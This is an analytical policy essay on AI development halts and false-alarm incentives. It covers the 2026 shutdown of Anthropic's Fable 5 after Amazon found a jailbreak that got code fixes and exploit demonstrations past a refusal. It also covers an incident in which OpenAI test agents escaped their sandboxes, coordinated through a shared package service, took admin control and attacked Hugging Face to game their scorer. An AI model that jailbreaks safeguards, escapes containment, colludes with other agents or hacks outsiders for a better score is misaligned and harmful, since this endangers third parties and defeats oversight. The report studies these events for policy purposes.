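If the order lapses after 30 days unless the authority proves its case, a false alarm gives the rival 3 units. With p at 0.3 the expected gain is 0.9, less than the expected cost of 1.5. If the order instead stays in force until the developer satisfies the authority, and the developer has a one in four chance of doing so each month, the halt lasts four months on average. The rival then gains an average of 12 units, and the plan has an expected profit of 2.1. Because the developer has to satisfy the authority, the forgery only needs to leave some doubt.

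What the developer has to prove matters as much. A developer may be able to show within days that a particular jailbreak no longer works, but it may be impossible to show that a model is safe in general, since there is always another prompt to try. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer is therefore much less open to abuse if it requires only that the reported fault be fixed. But a developer can sometimes patch a symptom and leave the cause, and most people would want more than a patch after a model has escaped from its test environment.

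The 30-day limit deters a rival only if the rival's gain arrives fairly evenly over time. If half of the 10 units came in the first month, as customers signed contracts elsewhere, the rival would break even. Some evidence suggests that customers return. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a June dip in the company's revenue growth largely to the limits on Fable, and reports that growth then rebounded. But one case is weak evidence, and a company's overall growth can recover while some customers stay away. The government's data retention rules also slowed Fable's adoption afterwards, so lifting an order may not end its effects.

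A halt also harms customers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. Even if the developer can easily reverse a halt, a small firm that depends on the product may not recover from it.

### Starting with a small measure

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, wrote after the June order that the government had no options between inaction and a shutdown. His alternative is a ladder of remedies:

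- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer patches the model and monitors its use.
- If the model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer may keep offering it on conditions, with narrower access and more logging.
- If it has a high-risk capability and people can get past the safeguards, the authority restricts it temporarily until the developer has made the required changes.
- An acute threat to national security leads to an emergency order and a classified review.

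An agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before a temporary order, and 30 days to give its reasons in writing. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and orders would lapse if it missed a deadline.

The ladder reduces the gain from a false alarm in two ways. Most reports would lead to a patch, which hardly helps a competitor, and a wrongful restriction would end within weeks. Using the figures above, a 30-day order gives a rival 3 units, so forcing one is worthwhile only if p is above 50%. But a short order seems less serious, so officials may grant it on weaker evidence. If they approved 60% of engineered claims instead of 30%, the plan would be worthwhile again. An authority that shortens its orders therefore can't relax its checks in proportion and keep the same protection.

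Matching the remedy to an incident's severity would also change how people cheat. When every finding leads to the same halt, a complainant only has to show that something went wrong. With graduated remedies, the complainant also has to get the incident classified as severe, so the natural way to cheat is to exaggerate a true finding.

When the alarm is true, a small first measure leaves people exposed for longer. Suppose that each day a dangerous model stays on sale costs the public h, and each day of unnecessary halt costs it k. Patching one jailbreak while sales continue stops 70% of the harm, and the patch itself costs almost nothing. If a fraction t of the accepted reports are genuine, the patch is the better first step when

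0.3 × t × h < (1 − t) × k

In the earlier example with 60 engineered reports and a loose check, t was 74%, so the patch is better unless a day of danger does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a day of unnecessary halt. With only 10 engineered reports, t was 94.5%, and the patch is better only if a day of danger does less than about a fifth as much harm. Starting small therefore makes most sense when false reports are common or the possible harm is modest. It makes little sense for irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen or the theft of a model's weights. Even Rasser's 72 hours could be too long in such cases, and an authority would need the power to act before checking, for a few days at most.

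### Four proposals compared

The proposals since 2023 differ widely in scope, partly because they address different problems. Coordinated pausing starts with a failed test, and Rasser's ladder starts with a security concern about one model. The draft treaty would stop work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) even if nothing had gone wrong. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter that at one count had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the automation of AI research.

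| Proposal | Who has to stop | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | The developer whose model failed, and others with similar models | Training, release, access and related publications | Open-ended | The model reaches a safety threshold |
| Draft treaty (2025) | Developers in every country the coalition can bring in | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited, potentially decades | The United States and China agree that the danger has passed |
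| July letter (2026) | Not specified, but the whole frontier | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ladder of remedies (2026) | One developer | Anything from nothing to access to the model | 30 days without a written finding | The government misses a deadline or fails to prove its case, or the developer fixes the fault |

Coordinated pausing comes closest to the middle row of the first table, since it covers large rivals with similar models and leaves out any developer that has not joined. Its effect depends largely on who decides when work resumes. In the voluntary version each developer decides for itself, and Alaga and Schuett expected the others to want to resume before the developer whose model had failed. If they did, the shared pause would become a halt on one company, which would benefit its rivals. Letting the developers vote would avoid that but might break competition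 law. An auditor or a regulator could hold everyone to the same date. Access is harder to control, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. If a foreign developer that publishes its weights agreed to the pause, its model could still spread.

Scher and colleagues insist on covering every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that a company elsewhere would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a deal between the United States and China. Covering every country also removes a foreign developer's motive to force a halt, because the halt would apply to it too. Their draft agreement allows training below 10²² operations without approval, and requires approval and monitoring between that level and 10²⁴, where a ban begins. People could keep using existing models.

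Since this halt would already be in force, a faked incident could not start it but could still tighten it. The official in charge of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could refuse approval, which would strongly protect against a false alarm causing a lasting change. However, either country could also block a tightening that was needed, or keep the whole halt going after the other thought it safe to stop. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only by giving up its large clusters of AI chips.

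The letter's signatories didn't ask for a halt. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the game in which two players both do worse because neither can trust the other. The first row of the table shows the reason for the pressure: a developer that stops alone loses 5, and each of its rivals gains 10. Because the letter names no trigger, it gives a fraudster no immediate opening, but the tools it requests could create one if governments tied them to incidents.

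### Do the leaders want a slowdown to keep their lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development across the whole industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share and investment was likely to end badly. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reported that investors more bluntly called the talk of a slowdown an attempt by the winners to capture the regulators, or a threat to open-source development.

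The charge fits the case where everyone stops training but keeps selling. Amodei's own words seem to support it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies would have to accept this to agree at all, but the company with the largest advantage has the most to preserve.

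Amodei replied that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he added that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic also took two steps that its competitors did not have to match. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

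These steps are fairly weak evidence of good faith. The 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, and a short delay would be a small sacrifice for a law that froze the leader's position. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the company, although one morning's trading proves little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate if the danger is real. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted an early pause on AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

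The signatories of the July letter are better evidence against the charge. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the younger company Thinking Machines, rivals with no obvious reason to help Anthropic stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. This isn't conclusive either, because companies that are behind may sign in the hope of catching up, and leading companies may share an interest in keeping newcomers out. The critics have interests too, since investors lose money if growth slows.

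A company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed, so its motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real, but it does matter in deciding who should write the rule. The leading company would prefer a freeze on everyone's training, companies behind it would prefer a halt that lets them continue research, and small developers would prefer a high size threshold. None of them should decide alone what triggers a halt, whom it covers or when it ends. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. This would help because their findings wouldn't depend on whether anyone believed him.

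## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 after a report from Amazon

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Officials acted after hearing from Amazon, which was Anthropic's investor, cloud supplier and competitor. This is the closest real case to the Larkfield example, but no public evidence shows that anyone staged the finding, forged it or reported it in bad faith. The two sides largely agree about what the model did but disagree about how dangerous it was.

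### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which approved organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic had helped create the alarm about such models. In April it had warned that an earlier Mythos model was too risky to distribute widely (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

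Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past one of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. This account relies on two people familiar with Amazon, so it may well be the version Amazon prefers.

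At least five other companies called senior officials to complain between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Neither Axios nor any public account since has identified them.

Friday's events are harder to establish. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about a jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until the afternoon.

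The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who used his power over exports to require a government licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. When Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline, he rang Lutnick that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*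 (2026).

The order stopped access to two models, but Anthropic could still train others, and its older models stayed on sale. The order affected research indirectly by keeping Anthropic's foreign staff away from the new models. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California researcher, complained to Reuters that it stopped even the company's Canadian and British employees from doing research and development, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

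Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

### What the researchers showed

Amazon has not published its report. The best outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request and appears to have been the only independent expert to do so. According to her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it for repairs instead. They then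 turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

Moussouris argued that defenders need an AI model to do this. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses.

The first public descriptions of the finding were slightly milder than later ones. On the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Its fuller account on 30 June added that in one case Fable had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, which security specialists call a proof of concept. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this ability had alarmed the White House. He said a proof of concept helps attackers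 break in but also helps defenders understand what to protect.

These facts rule out most forms of manipulation. Anthropic studied the report and accepted that its model had behaved as described, so nobody fabricated the incident. Nobody has suggested that a hidden party arranged it. The researchers did provoke the failure, as a red team does, but Amazon told Anthropic about it. The finding could still have been inflated, which can happen without dishonesty. If it was, Amazon's researchers may not have been responsible, because a chief executive relayed their written report to the Treasury secretary by phone, and a different department issued the order.

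### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic defended itself mainly by testing other available models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It considered all of these models less capable than Fable 5.

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
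| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic gave the first three only as examples of "many" models that could find the vulnerabilities, so the blanks in the third column don't mean that the other models failed.

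If the results are right, attackers could still do what Amazon's researchers had done after Fable was withdrawn. One of the models tested, Kimi, comes from a Chinese company that the order didn't cover. However, the accused developer ran the test itself and did not publish success rates, so readers can't tell whether, for example, Fable succeeded on the first attempt while a weaker model needed fifty. Outsiders can use most of these models but would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

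The test was too easy to tell a weak model from a strong one, since even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the exploit demonstration. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the same technique would have unlocked harder work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Finding that out would require trying the technique on difficult targets. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Stamos similarly said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Both statements are plausible, but neither comes with a published test.

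Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* to ask the government to lift the controls. More than 40 security specialists had signed it by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot could review code in a similar way, and that AI had been finding bugs at superhuman levels since the previous year. They also asked officials to assess future AI risks through an open, scientific process. Moussouris said that her fellow signatories hadn't read the Amazon report, so the letter is weak evidence of what Amazon had found, though it is good evidence of what security teams were already doing with AI.

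### What the government tested

The government said it had done its own analysis. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

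If CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong, the urgency of 12 June looks odd. The two accounts are still compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and have a gap that officials want closed. But one account comes from an unnamed official and the other from the company, so CAISI's own findings would be more useful than either.

The official said that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter. Amazon shared its report on Thursday night, so any testing before the order took less than a day. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its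 War Against Anthropic* (Wong, 2026), a White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious" but said the details were classified.

Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

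### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and previously its lead official on AI, set out the administration's case on 13 June (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking ability of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks found this refusal hypocritical in a company that put safety first and had lobbied for regulation of Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said it was hard to call a bypass to a cyberweapon anything but serious.

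The last argument holds only if Amazon had found a real bypass to Mythos's full abilities. Such a bypass would be serious, but Anthropic argued that Amazon had not found one.

The complaint about Amodei's attitude is harder to dismiss. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic had warned the world about these models, and a voluntary pause of a few days while it checked would have been consistent with those warnings. But the fix that satisfied officials took more than two weeks, so the 90-minute deadline in practice required the company to withdraw the product. Anthropic also wrote that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence, although it had reviewed the report that it believed had prompted the order.

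The two sides also disagree about what the government knew beforehand. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials claimed Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The company maintained that it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable. A source close to the company had earlier made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

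### The suspicion of Chinese access

Albergotti (2026) reported a further reason in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear how officials had come to suspect this or what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

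In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This fear about the future does not confirm that anyone had already gained access.

Other reporting makes it likely that officials were uneasy before Amazon called. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the newcomers, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the company's access soon after the government asked. The company named in press accounts denied any such links. The National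 Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because letters of this kind don't require it.

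### Who stood to gain

Amazon had conflicting interests in the shutdown. GeekWire reported that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon also supplied much of Anthropic's computing, and its cloud service lost Fable when the model went offline. But Amazon sells competing models too, and one analyst told Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, that it would often see Anthropic as the enemy. Another said that a company losing the race isn't hurt much when the leader stumbles.

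Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes it an unlikely saboteur, though it might have valued its own AI business more highly. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If, for illustration, Amazon owned 5% of it, every 1% fall in that value would cost Amazon about $480 million on paper, nearly five times the $100 million that Larkfield's competitor hoped to gain. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a bad time for an investor to damage it.

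Amazon's conduct also fits an honest warning better than an attempt to halt a competitor. It told Anthropic about the flaw, and Jassy reportedly spoke of a danger from all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though Nolan thought it unclear whether the testing was Amazon's own idea. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. This doesn't address its motive, but it is what a large government contractor would ordinarily say.

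Outsiders can't assess the five other companies in this way. If they were customers worried about their own systems, their calls made the warning more credible. If some were developers competing with Anthropic and owned no part of it, they had the motive that Amazon mostly lacked. If the companies had only heard about Amazon's result and hadn't tested Fable themselves, their calls added almost nothing to Amazon's report, because they were all relying on the same evidence.

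The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made that denial less convincing by posting that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have dropped Anthropic, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits 'partly' due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) reported. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

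Some evidence suggests that the administration was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had earlier helped bring Anthropic back into favour. The administration also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, and OpenAI did so. Officials who merely wanted to punish Anthropic had no need to delay OpenAI. The quarrel more probably affected how much benefit of the doubt Anthropic received on 12 June.

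Anthropic had reasons to play down the finding, including its upcoming share sale, and it chose who would review the report. Moussouris said the company was not paying her, according to Wong's article, quoted in Willison (2026). She also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, which gives her some standing with the department she criticised. Even so, a review is easy to dismiss when the accused developer picks the reviewer, and officials did dismiss this one.

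### How far one case can guide a rule

One halt after a known complaint is not enough to estimate p, the chance that a claim succeeds, because nobody outside the government knows how many companies have complained about a competitor's model without result. The circumstances were also unusually favourable to a complaint, because a security agency was already asking for controls and the administration distrusted the developer. A manipulator couldn't arrange those conditions but, if well informed, could wait for them.

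No one can say for certain whether the halt was a false alarm, because no rule defined a qualifying incident. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases, since every model has some narrow jailbreak. An administration official replied, in effect, that the standard applied only to models at the level of Mythos or above. On that reading, the trigger was a bypass combined with a very capable model, and the comparison test matters less than Anthropic thought.

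The episode shows that a complaint may need to pass few checks before a company withdraws a model. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and by Friday night Anthropic had withdrawn a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The published comparison with other models came afterwards, and the public learned of Amazon's part through leaks. As far as anyone can tell, the complaint was honest, but no check on the public record would have stopped a dishonest one.

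It is less clear that a dishonest complaint would have benefited a rival. At the earlier rate of one unit for every ten days off the market, the 18 days until Lutnick lifted the controls would have given the rival 1.8 units. With p at 0.3, the expected gain is about 0.5, well below the expected cost of 1.5. But Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice", so on 12 June a rival might have hoped they would last for months. It would also have had to consider that the same concerns could delay its own next release. They held up OpenAI's model, although OpenAI had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the White House.

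### The threat of a repeat

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the letter set no criteria for restoring the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for grading jailbreaks, which might help settle the next dispute about severity before the government issues an order.

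Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing them with the government before release. That may encourage developers to cooperate, and it also shows competitors that the government is willing to act.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could follow. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company believed such measures could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome. If that is right, a rival can gain from an accusation even when the authority later withdraws the order.

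## AI incidents that were called fake, staged or exaggerated

Anthropic and the US government at least agreed on what Fable 5 had done. In other cases, people have doubted that an incident happened or suspected that it was staged. The best documented of these cases is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and some people dismissed the admission as marketing.

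### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model kept for internal use, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents could all reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they began using it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They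 counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Part of the explanation is that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs, by its makers' estimate, can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found out how to produce the right answers but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

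OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July and shows that the company had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the research environment. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the package service crashed, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the holes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found a new way out the next day.

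Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems. The company had told law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

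### Why people called it marketing

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) described an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Some readers thought this sounded like boasting. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quoted a social media user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

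Security specialists made a more careful complaint. Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He accepted that the attack was real but thought the story should be the recklessness behind it. Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, pointed out that both companies came out looking good, since OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open, collaborative safety work.

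Hugging Face did have an interest of this kind. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations, including Hugging Face, to promote open tools for security. Campaigners and politicians also made use of the incident. The director of ControlAI, a group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, renewed his call for one, and two members of Congress proposed a law that would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down.

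Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, made the best sceptical case. She objected that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, presented its own control failure as proof of how capable its models were, though she said explicitly that she was not accusing the company of orchestrating the breach. She quoted Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". On this view, the incident was real but the developer exaggerated it. This is awkward for a halt rule, which usually has to guard against developers playing incidents down.

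### Why the attack was real

The sequence of events rules out a hoax by OpenAI alone. Hugging Face published its account and went to law enforcement five days before OpenAI admitted anything, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had reported the attack while the culprit was still unknown. In a joint hoax, Hugging Face would have had to invent a breach of its own security, report it to the authorities and advise its users to replace their access tokens, all to promote another company's product.

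The two companies' records are also consistent. When OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face which credentials they had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had started from its own evidence, before either knew of the connection. This is much stronger evidence than a confession, which can be false, because a company can't easily plant matching traces in somebody else's investigation.

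The attack on Hugging Face could have been real and still staged, if someone at OpenAI directed the agents to carry it out and hid this. The transcripts are evidence against that. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw, and that agents joined the attack while recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Similar message boards had also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behaviour was not unique to one carefully arranged test.

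OpenAI also had a lot to lose. In its safety framework, it had promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking ability until suitable safeguards were ready, and according to Platformer, AI safety experts took the attack as a sign of such ability. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Several governments then took an interest in its testing. OpenAI had less damaging ways to advertise, but companies do misjudge publicity, so this is weaker evidence than the matching records.

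It is harder to rule out that someone might have left the test environment loosely secured on purpose, hoping for impressive behaviour without planning any particular attack. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and the repairs of early July suggest that staff were trying to keep the agents in. But transcripts of what the agents did can't settle what people intended. Knowing exactly what the agents were told would help, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the specific prompt.

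Klonick's argument about exaggeration has held up fairly well. In its first announcement, OpenAI described a "highly isolated" environment and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later report showed that the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, that nobody at the company connected it with Hugging Face until the next day, and that staff had not acted on earlier warnings. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release" in the announcement, but said a week later that it was an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

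Carelessness doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI built a weak sandbox, but it also put very capable models in it. The agents found flaws in the package service that its maker didn't know about, and hundreds of them divided up the work of attacking a company that was defending itself. The distinction between careless testing and the models' behavior matters mostly for the remedy. Fixing a weak sandbox requires better testing practice, so Klonick wanted incident reports, independent audits and liability rules rather than a kill switch. A model that attacks outsiders to improve its test score is also a reason to look at how the developer trains it.

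### How far the outside inquiry could see

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed scope also left out several questions that a regulator would ask, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

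OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators said that, except where noted, these removals hid nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions with the aim of not discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, which is a reason to read the report's tone more cautiously than its facts.

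The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

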